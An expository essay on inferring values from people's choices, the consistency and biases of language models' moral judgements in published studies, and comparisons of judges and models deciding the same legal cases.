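Watching people for longer would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of values, R, and a planner, p, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all her skills, biases and lapses. Her behaviour in every possible situation is then

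π = p(R).

Even if we know a person's behaviour, π, perfectly, we can't work out their values, R, because for any values there is some planner that would turn them into this behaviour. A woman who gives the kidney to the lighter drinker may value exactly what she did, may want the opposite but be so irrational that she always picks what she values least, or may value nothing and act from habit.

The Bradley–Terry model has the same problem. Replace every score with its inverse, qᵢ = 1/pᵢ, and assume that people tend to choose the option they value less:

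P(i chosen over j) = qⱼ / (qᵢ + qⱼ) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Both versions predict the same choices, so no number of observed choices could support one over the other. We reject the second version because we already believe that people usually choose what they value more.

One might hope to rule out such absurd explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. Once we have described someone's behaviour, it takes very little to add that she values whatever she does. Reversing both her values and her planner adds little more than two minus signs. A realistic account has to say how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, so it is probably longer than the absurd ones. (They argue for this last claim but don't prove it.)

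Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and his confident manner has convinced her that he has the one hand that beats hers. Calling makes sense either way. We might learn more from how she reached her decision, but only if we could tell which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob.

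Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about which values people are likely to have or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Tan, Carroll and colleagues favour another assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), that mistakes come mainly from limited time and attention. This would give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. It may be hard to apply to moral choices, since Keswani and colleagues found that slower answers tended to be slightly less stable.

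Hardly anyone doubts that people usually choose what they value more, but the assumptions make a practical difference when it is unclear which of two verdicts is the mistake. In Troop and Lagnado's study, for example, most people sided with the patient with multiple sclerosis when they judged his case first, but not when they judged it second. A model that averages the verdicts from both orders assumes that neither order gives a better view of the case. Someone who thinks that comparison improves judgement should give more weight to the verdicts of people who judged his case second.

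Asking people for their reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend, would help, but we would still need assumptions. The people in their study with the steadiest answers said that more features mattered to them than their choices seemed to reflect. Either they misdescribed how they had decided, or they didn't account for things they cared about. To decide which, we have to assume something about when to trust what people say over what they do.

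### What the scores leave out

Tan and colleagues object to treating values as preferences that a formula can recover. The formulas they criticise usually assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that the probability of choosing an option rises with its utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c)).

The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the best option. With two options, the model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model, with each option's score equal to exp(βU). AI developers make similar assumptions when they use people's comparisons to train language models.

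Part of the objection is that people's mistakes are partly systematic. Framing effects push many people in the same direction, so collecting more answers to the same question makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

A different problem is that the model treats preferential gaps as ties. Suppose a group of people, like the charity director, have no preference between the flood rescue and the clinic. When they have to choose, they pick each half the time, so the model gives both the same score. The same people choose the rescue with an extra $1,000 over the rescue alone 95% of the time, which makes the first option's score 19 times as high. The model must then predict that 95% of them will also choose the rescue with the extra money over the clinic. But if their preferences have a gap, the extra money doesn't make them prefer the rescue to the clinic, and they may still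 split evenly. Tan and colleagues suggest representations that keep different values separate or give each option a range of utilities, so that some pairs can remain unranked.

Tan and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that a preference shows which option someone favours but not why. People who favour the 30-year-old patient may think that younger patients will gain more years from a kidney, or that the old have already had their fair share of life. If the younger patient has only two years to live, the first reason favours the older patient, while the second still favours the younger. The survey's scores fit both reasons equally well, so a hospital can't use them to decide such a case. Tan and colleagues would instead model how people evaluate each option by several standards, how they weigh those standards against one another if they can, and only then how they decide.

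They accept that fitted scores can be useful in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off. Breaking ties between kidney patients may be one such task, because one patient has to get the kidney and leaving them unranked doesn't decide who. But they think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. Freedman and colleagues partly did this by asking which features ought to count before asking anyone to choose between patients, and by leaving out race, which most people considered unacceptable to use. Patients, donors and surgeons could go further and discuss whether heavy drinking should count against someone, and why. The fitted scores would show them how a group of strangers had chosen, but they would still have to decide whether those choices were fair.

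## How consistent the moral judgements of language models are

A language model may judge the same case differently when asked again, whereas a formula fitted to people's judgements always gives the same patient the same score. The model writes an answer by calculating how probable each possible next word is and then picking one, and a setting called temperature controls how much the pick depends on chance. Researchers therefore need to check that a model's judgements are consistent before using them to learn about human values. They have repeated questions, reworded them, compared answers with moral theories and tested whether preferences fit a ranking. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

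### The same question again

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave each post to four models from 2024 and early 2025, three times per model. Each time, the model had to blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts. DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four, did so on 86.6%.

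People look less consistent than the models, but they were judging harder cases. Within a week, 14% of the ratings of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's difficult dilemmas switched sides. In more than half of the forum posts, the models blamed the other person, and those verdicts were the most consistent. A model also doesn't change over a week as a person can, and it keeps no memory of its earlier answer, so almost the only thing that can differ between two runs is the random sampling.

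Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all of that randomness, because the model then picks the most probable word every time. But the resulting stability can hide uncertainty. If one verdict has a probability of 51% and its opposite 49%, the model will give the first on every run, and nobody who sees only the verdicts can tell that it was nearly undecided. That uncertainty still matters when a post is edited. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models about some posts fifteen times, and where a model's verdicts varied a lot, they were roughly twice as likely to change after an edit.

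### The same facts in other words

The researchers had another model make these edits to the posts. Some edits were trivial, such as adding that the weather was warm. Others retold the story in the first or third person, without the forum's slang and abbreviations. In a separate test on 100 posts, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the posts. They asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt (a separate message where developers put instructions that apply to the whole conversation), or gave no instructions. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

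| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (any disagreement in three runs) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| A trivial detail | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| The story, retold without forum language | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
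| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of trivial edits as noise, since on average the models disagreed with themselves about as often when the post was unchanged. This comparison overstates the noise, because the first row counts a post if any of three answers differed, and a single new answer will differ from the usual verdict less often than that. Even with noise measured this way, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict nearly twice as often after a trivial edit as without one.

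Most of the larger effect of retelling seems to come from the story no longer sounding like a post on that forum, though the researchers attribute it to the narrator's point of view. The posts were already in the first person, and retelling them in the first person still changed 21.3% of verdicts. Switching to the third person raised this only to 27.3%. On the forum, 98.6% of commenters' verdicts favour one side, according to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). The models had probably learned this custom along with the forum's language, since they more often blamed everyone or no one after the retelling.

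The last three rows are not directly comparable with the ones above, because the 100 posts contained equal numbers of each verdict and so more ambiguous quarrels than usual. The last row also includes some errors of interpretation, because without instructions the models wrote free-form advice, and another model had to decide which verdict it amounted to. When two people tried this on 100 replies, they agreed on 66% of them. They agreed on 89% about whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so it is safer to rely on that. The share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9% when the models were not asked for a verdict.

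Some changes of verdict are defensible. In one case, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, and three of the four models blamed no one. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models blamed him. A human reader might also take that sentence as a sign that he hadn't listened to her. Moving identical instructions from one message to another gives no such reason to change a verdict.

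Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. *SaGE*, an early measure of this by Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), scored eleven models on how similar the rules behind their answers stayed when moral questions were paraphrased. The best scored 0.681, where 1 would mean full consistency, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than GPT-4. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. With only ten pairs, though, the true rate for any of these models could be some 20 percentage points from the measured one. When the same study varied demographic details about the people involved, GPT-5.5's verdict changed in two of ten scenarios, or one of ten if it reasoned before answering.

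### A theory and its applications

A judge can also be inconsistent by accepting a principle and then deciding against it. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, cites a 2024 finding that models' answers to a questionnaire about which values matter were significantly inconsistent with their ratings of particular misdeeds. People have similarly accepted rules for choosing gambles and then made choices that broke them.

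Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions between a model's answers to questions based on the same ethical theory. They wrote four scenarios, each with three questions in the spirit of deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), three for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics (which looks at a person's character). They put the questions to three small models, translated the answers into formal logic, partly by hand and partly with Google's Gemini models, and checked each pair of answers within a group of three for conflicts. In the worst case, 78% of the pairs conflicted.

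That figure is seven pairs out of nine, from the deontological questions about one scenario, in which you tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. Across all scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or 18%.

Even some of the 19 are doubtful. In one question, the model Llama was asked whether lying to your mother is morally correct, given that it breaks a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, it was asked whether telling her the truth is morally correct, given that this puts a rigid rule ahead of your duty to protect her. Llama replied both times that the lie could be an act of compassion. It added in one answer that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in the other that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean the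 same thing, but statements can differ in meaning without contradicting each other.

The questions also didn't include an instruction to reason as a deontologist, so answers that mixed duties with consequences didn't contradict any principle the models had accepted. The study does show that small models give more weight to the considerations a question mentions. Testing whether a model contradicts its own principle would require getting it to state that principle first.

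### Whether their preferences fit a ranking

The best-known evidence for coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from getting a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness, and showed them two at a time to 23 models, the newest of which were from 2024. The model had to say which outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the outcomes and averaged the answers. They then assumed that each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, which implies

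P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. As with the kidney patients, the fitted means form a transitive ranking whatever the answers were. The real test was whether they could predict choices that the researchers had left out when fitting them.

The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Circular preferences among three outcomes also became rarer, occurring in less than 1% of triples in the largest models. If coin tosses decided each preference, 25% of triples would be circular, because two of the eight ways to decide three pairs form a circle.

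The fitted utilities also had some ugly implications. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this by fitting a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life equals ten American ones when the two values of b differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. This could mean that nationality made a large difference to the model's choices, or that the number of lives made very little.

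### What the format adds

Critics have mostly objected to making models choose "A" or "B". *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between nationalities with GPT-4o on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model consistently valued all lives equally. When the researchers removed the midpoint, a ranking of nationalities appeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two values were equal or that it depends. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time.

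The forced choices may still be meaningful despite the neutral answers. A model with no leaning should choose at random or fall back on a habit such as always answering "A", and neither would rank countries consistently. But a forced choice doesn't distinguish a slight leaning from an overwhelming one. Many of the forced answers would also never appear in ordinary use, where a model can decline to rank people. A model that always answers "it depends" is perfectly consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who has to make a decision.

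Models also often favour whichever option has a certain label. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that on close comparisons GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whatever the options were. They think this is how models express indifference, because the utilities fit much better after averaging the answers over both orders of the options. But averaging would also improve the fit if the habit were overriding weak preferences, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

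Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran a test without averaging. They took short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating a different value, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm, and asked five models which of two was morally worse. The seven values made 21 pairs. They used six groups of descriptions, ranging from more to less severe, and presented the pairs in each group in both orders, so the five models produced 60 sets of choices. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer instead of repeating questions.

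The models' favoured answers fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. If coin tosses decided the 21 comparisons among seven things, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. But the models gave their favoured answers a probability of at least 90% in only 8 of the 60 sets. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the two options changed the ranking or the places where it broke down.

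An order effect can even create a ranking. If a model always picks the first option, and each pair is presented in the order of some fixed list, its choices will be perfectly transitive because they reproduce that list. Swapping the options will then reverse the ranking. Something like this may have happened with Grok. In one group, it ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven before the swap and the second least bad after it, and most of the other values reversed as well.

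When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking. The four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people ranked them in an earlier study. The researchers call this an artefact of averaging. They are right that the models don't behave this way in use, because a user asks one question in one order and never sees the average. But averaging noise would not make four models agree with one another and with people. The averages more likely reflect a real tendency that is often too weak to outweigh the effect of the order of the options.

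In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether five language models' choices stayed consistent as an outcome improved. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used a model to write seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. The five models then chose between each version and 30 other outcomes. As an outcome improves, a model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative. The table shows how many of the 3,000 series passed this test, where a series is the seven versions of one outcome compared with one alternative. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

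| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a series fails if it dips at any of its six steps. If dips were independent, GPT-5.4 could score 58.6% while dipping at only about one step in twelve. Reasoning improved scores at every model size, but larger models did not reliably score higher. The size result doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' trend, which covers a much wider range, from models a fraction of the size of a modern one up to GPT-4o. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested reasoning models on the forum posts, 19% of verdicts still changed with the instructions.

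A ranking that fits a model's choices may also predict little of its other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models could answer freely, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But according to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), offering models outcomes that they ranked highly did not improve their work, although urging them to make an effort did. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar gap outside morality. Six models estimated what a person would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms, and their prices for single items didn't match the price differences they gave when comparing two. The utilities in these studies describe how a model answers a certain type of question, and so far there is little reason to expect them to predict its answers to another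 type.

### Steady answers that lean one way

Suppose there is a correct rating t for how wrong some act is, and that a model's ratings vary around an average of m. Then

average squared error = (m − t)² + variance.

Repeating a question measures only how much a model's verdicts vary. The verdicts can still be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-making*, found two such leanings that were stronger in language models than in people. One is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting when the consequences don't justify it. The other is a yes–no bias, a tendency to give one of those answers whatever the question. A model that leans towards "no" might give that answer both when asked whether the visitor to the chemical plant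 may divert the gas and when asked whether he may leave it alone. Its answers could be perfectly stable when the questions are repeated and still leave the visitor with no permitted option.

Averaging a model's answers over both phrasings would cancel this bias, just as averaging over both orders of the options cancels a habit of picking "A". Omission bias is harder to remove because acting and not acting are different options, and some moral theories hold that the difference matters. Whether a model's preference for inaction is a bias depends on which theory is right.

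The forum studies found that models tended to excuse people. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 went the other way. Russo and colleagues gave ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, 1,618 rewritten posts from the same forum, repeating each post as many times as people had commented on it. The models agreed with people when nearly everyone gave the same verdict, but when people were split almost evenly, even the best models often gave a single verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. The models also mentioned a narrower range of values. Their ten most common, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common.

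If a language model gives the same verdict every time on a question that divides the public, the verdict isn't necessarily wrong, but the consistency is no evidence that the question has been settled. A slight bias in training could produce that consistency just as well as a good argument could.

Kirgis found that language models weigh moral values differently from the American public. He had 21 models from 2025 or earlier rate 116 misdeeds that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. On average, the models were harsher than the Americans on cruelty, unfairness and restrictions of liberty, and more lenient on disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity. For most developers, the more capable models' ratings were further from the public's. Kirgis couldn't tell which stage of training caused the differences, and differing from the average American is not in itself a mistake.

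Asking several models might not reveal a bias they share. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different developers' models became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. On the forum posts, pairs of models agreed on only 63% to 77% of verdicts, but when they do agree, it is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who learned their values separately.

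Language models can repeat a verdict more reliably than people, and the best of them can rank many outcomes without preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They are much worse at ignoring morally irrelevant details, such as which option comes first. A hospital using a model to allocate kidneys could fix the wording, the order of the options and the sampling temperature, so that identical patients would nearly always get identical answers. But in close cases those settings might decide who gets the kidney, and the same kind of patient could lose every time.

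## Judges and language models given the same law

When people dispute the answer to a moral question, nobody can count how often a language model gets it wrong. Errors are easier to count in law because the rules are written down. If a statute caps damages at $250,000 and a judge awards $750,000, anyone can see that the judge departed from the statute, whether or not the cap is fair. Researchers can also give judges and models the same case and change one detail at a time. But they can identify errors this way only if the written law settles the case, and in the best-known comparison it may not have done so for most of the judges.

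### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav war-crimes tribunal. A senior officer had supported an army that killed civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. He argued that his support was criminal only if he had specifically directed it towards those crimes.

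Some judges received an earlier tribunal decision that rejected this requirement, which favoured upholding the conviction. The others received one that accepted it, which favoured overturning the conviction. The officer was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the officer's character.

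Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students, in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024). In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave each version of the case to GPT-4o 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent favours | Officer | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
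|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Remorseful | 4 of 10 | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unrepentant | 7 of 7 | 92% | 96% |
| Overturning | Remorseful | 5 of 6 | 60% | 80% |
| Overturning | Unrepentant | 7 of 8 | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the officer's character. The judges did the opposite, upholding the conviction of the unrepentant officer in 14 of 15 cases and that of the remorseful one in 9 of 16.

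Nearly all of that difference comes from the ten judges in the first row, six of whom overturned the conviction. Three of the 31 judges overturned it even though their written reasons pointed towards upholding it, and a few such mistakes matter in a sample this small. The judges' indifference to precedent is better established, since *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries.

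The precedent was persuasive and not binding, so judges who went against it didn't break any rule. GPT-4o also had less to read than the judges did. The trial judgment was too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It then stopped following the precedent but still treated the two officers alike, and wrote that the remorseful officer's later work for reconciliation did not cancel his guilt. When they asked how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth.

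The judges never mentioned sympathy in their explanations. Posner and Saran suggest that this partly explains GPT-4o's behaviour, since a model that learns about judging from published opinions is exposed to the reasons judges give but not to everything that influences their decisions.

### Which state's law applies

In the second experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident dispute between a badly injured passenger and the friend who had been driving. A court had already set her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The two friends lived in one of these states and crashed in the other, and the passenger sued in a third.

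If that third state was Wyoming, the court had to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Lawyers call this a rule. If it was South Dakota, the court had to apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. This is a standard, which leaves more to the judge. Klerman and Spamann took the standard to require the law of the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, for instance by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

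Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same documents, 25 times for each of the eight versions. In all 200 runs, it chose the law that the experimenters counted as correct. The judges did so 32 times out of 61, or 52%. Sympathy had no detectable effect on either. The judges' results below combine the versions that differ only in who was sympathetic, and their counts are calculated from the published percentages.

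| Court | Place of accident | Friends' home | Law counted as correct | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, with cap | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, with cap | 6 of 23 |

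The judges followed the rule in 10 of 13 cases (77%) and the standard in 22 of 48 (46%). With only 13 judges under the rule, Klerman and Spamann saw at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do. The design is also flawed, because the rule and the standard pointed to different states as well as differing in precision. Judges may have departed from the standard because it was vague, or because they thought the law of the place of the accident should apply.

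The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. When the law counted as correct had no cap, 23 of 33 judges applied it, compared with only 9 of 28 when it had a cap. They departed from the correct law most often in the last row, where choosing Nebraska law avoided the cap and also meant applying the law of the place where the accident happened.

Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has a single right answer. The legal text behind it lists several factors, including where the injury happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. According to a comment on the text, the state where both parties live is only "likely" to be the right one. One judge chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, and Posner and Saran aren't sure that this was a mistake. If it wasn't, only the 13 judges under the Wyoming rule faced a question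 with one correct answer, and three of them got it wrong. GPT-5 may have followed the standard less closely than its perfect score suggests, since it treated a presumption as if it had no exceptions.

Each judge decided only one version of the case, so the 52% reflects disagreement between judges and doesn't show that any one judge was inconsistent. We can't tell from it whether the same judge would have applied the standard differently to a second case, or whether the order of the cases would have mattered, as it did for the lifeboat jurors.

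Other models varied widely in how often they chose the law counted as correct. Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, but Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 chose it only 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the friends lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, so it was perfectly uniform but no more accurate than chance. The two Llama models that Posner and Saran tested avoided the cap, much as the judges had.

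### Told to follow the law, or to do justice

The judges who avoided the cap may have been weighing the law against what they thought was fair. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) studied this conflict directly in six experiments that used short written cases to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The experiments collected about 50,000 decisions.

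Unlike the models, people balanced legal rules against justice. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasons. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people but made little difference to the models. Mentioning sympathy, or asking the models to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

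Suppose a widow files a claim one day late. A model told to follow the deadline rejects it, and one told to do justice may accept it. Neither instruction specifies how much a day's delay should count against her hardship, so whoever chooses the instruction has largely decided her case. A human judge might excuse a day's delay but not a year's. If the judge would do the same for every claimant in the widow's position, she is applying a rule with an exception, which is coherent. People in the war study likewise chose compromises between civilians and soldiers without contradicting themselves.

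Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes research on contracts in which GPT-4o also favoured strict rules. People sometimes waived their rights, or shared a loss, when the other party fell into genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally right as well as legally correct. So its preference for rules doesn't come only from being told to follow the law.

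Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a hundred runs of GPT-4o are more like one person answering a hundred times than a hundred people with different values. A fairer test of human noise would have each person judge the same case repeatedly.

### Mistakes or corrections

One explanation for the judges' departures is that they made mistakes. They had less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult, and Posner and Saran suggest that some misidentified the state where the passenger lived. The other explanation is that judges depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result. This is close to the view of the legal realists, who argue that moral and practical considerations, as well as formal law, influence judges. Formalists think judges should apply the law as it stands, as GPT-5 did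 in this experiment.

Posner defended human judges in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. But experienced judges deciding differently from students doesn't show that they decide better. Experience can teach judges when a rule works badly, but it can also make them too confident in their first impressions.

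The judges in the war-crimes case do not seem to have been correcting the law. An officer's later regret might justify a shorter sentence, but the judges were deciding whether he was guilty of aiding the crimes. His regret might conceivably be evidence of what he intended at the time, but none of the judges wrote that it was. If they had thought the law on aiding war crimes was too harsh, they should have thought so for the unrepentant officer too.

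The accident case is a better example of correction. The cap would leave the passenger with a third of what a court had found she was owed, and a judge can object to that whether or not he likes her. According to Posner and Saran, fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and the Kansas court struck down that state's cap in 2019, after the experiment had ended.

Those courts rejected the caps openly and gave their reasons, and their rulings applied to everyone. A judge who avoids the cap by choosing Nebraska law helps only the plaintiff in her case, and another passenger with the same injuries could get $500,000 less from a different judge. Dawes made a similar complaint about admissions committees that make exceptions. Even if the cap is unjust, avoiding it case by case is unfair to people whose cases go to other judges. GPT-5 would remove that unfairness, but if the cap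 is unjust, it would impose the same injustice on every victim.

### Reading the law as well as applying it

In the accident case, the documents set out the competing rules and precedents. Many other legal disputes are about what a word means. In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing a ground-level trampoline, and proposed that judges might consult language models about the ordinary meaning of such words.

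In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object that consulting a language model doesn't remove the judge's own values from the decision. Suppose a sign says "no vehicles in the park". A judge could ask a model what share of the public would call an ambulance a vehicle, or could measure how closely the model associates the two words. Results from both methods have correlated with a survey of 2,800 people. But even a perfect estimate of public usage wouldn't settle whether the rule should keep out an ambulance, because that depends partly on what the rule is for.

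Models' readings of legal texts also change with the form of the question. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) notes that most earlier claims about their reliability rested on isolated examples. The exception was the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who had a model paraphrase legal scenarios and then compared the answers. Posner and Saran report that Choi found models were highly sensitive to phrasing and often disagreed with one another.

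In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real cases, each asking which of two parties should win. Even at a temperature of zero, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes changed their answer when given the identical question again. For some models, this happened on up to half of the questions.

These results are compatible with GPT-5's perfect score. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose hard questions and tested older models, whereas the accident case came with a rule or a strong presumption that favoured one answer. GPT-5's answers also stayed the same when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy directly. But they didn't reword the legal materials, so the score shows that GPT-5 can uniformly apply the law it is given in one kind of case, and is little evidence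 of how steadily it would interpret a vague word such as "landscaping".

Two models can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked several models whether to break a contract when doing so would be economically efficient. On identical cases, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. Two law firms relying on different models could therefore give their clients opposite advice about the same contract. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some more likely to recommend breaking the contract and others less likely.

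## Whether a consistent machine exposes human inconsistency or reflects it

In the car accident case, GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, while only about half of the judges did. It is tempting to conclude that the machine exposed the judges, who accept the law but don't apply it reliably. Written out, the argument is:

1. People endorse a certain rule.
2. A machine applies that rule uniformly to a set of cases.
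3. People's own verdicts on the same cases differ from the machine's.
4. So people are inconsistent.

The conclusion follows only if the machine applies the exact rule that people endorse, and people endorse that rule without exceptions. Someone who thinks the machine's verdicts reflect how it was built will deny premise 2, while someone who thinks the rule left something out will deny premise 1, on the grounds that people never accepted the rule as complete.

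Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs qualifying. A judge who ignores a damages cap in every case breaks the law and violates a rule she says she accepts, but her verdicts are consistent with one another because she treats like cases alike.

### Algorithms as detectors

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues made a similar argument in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020). When a manager rejects a woman for a job, nobody can find out what he would have done if she had been a man, and even he may not know. But anyone with access to a hiring algorithm can run it again with only the applicant's sex changed. Its developers also had to choose an outcome for it to predict and data for it to learn from, and investigators can examine those choices. Kleinberg and his colleagues concluded that, with the right laws, algorithms could make discrimination easier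 to detect.

That argument is about discrimination by algorithms. To learn about people, we have to compare their decisions with an algorithm's, as Kleinberg and another group had done with bail in New York City. Under state law, judges there were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court when deciding whom to release before trial. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk and found that judges had released many of the defendants it ranked as riskiest while jailing others it ranked lower. They estimated that following the algorithm's ranking could reduce jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime.

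The researchers also considered whether the judges might have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups fairly. The algorithm could do better on those as well. This is about as strong as the exposure argument gets, because the law specified the one thing that mattered and the researchers also checked the most likely unofficial aims.

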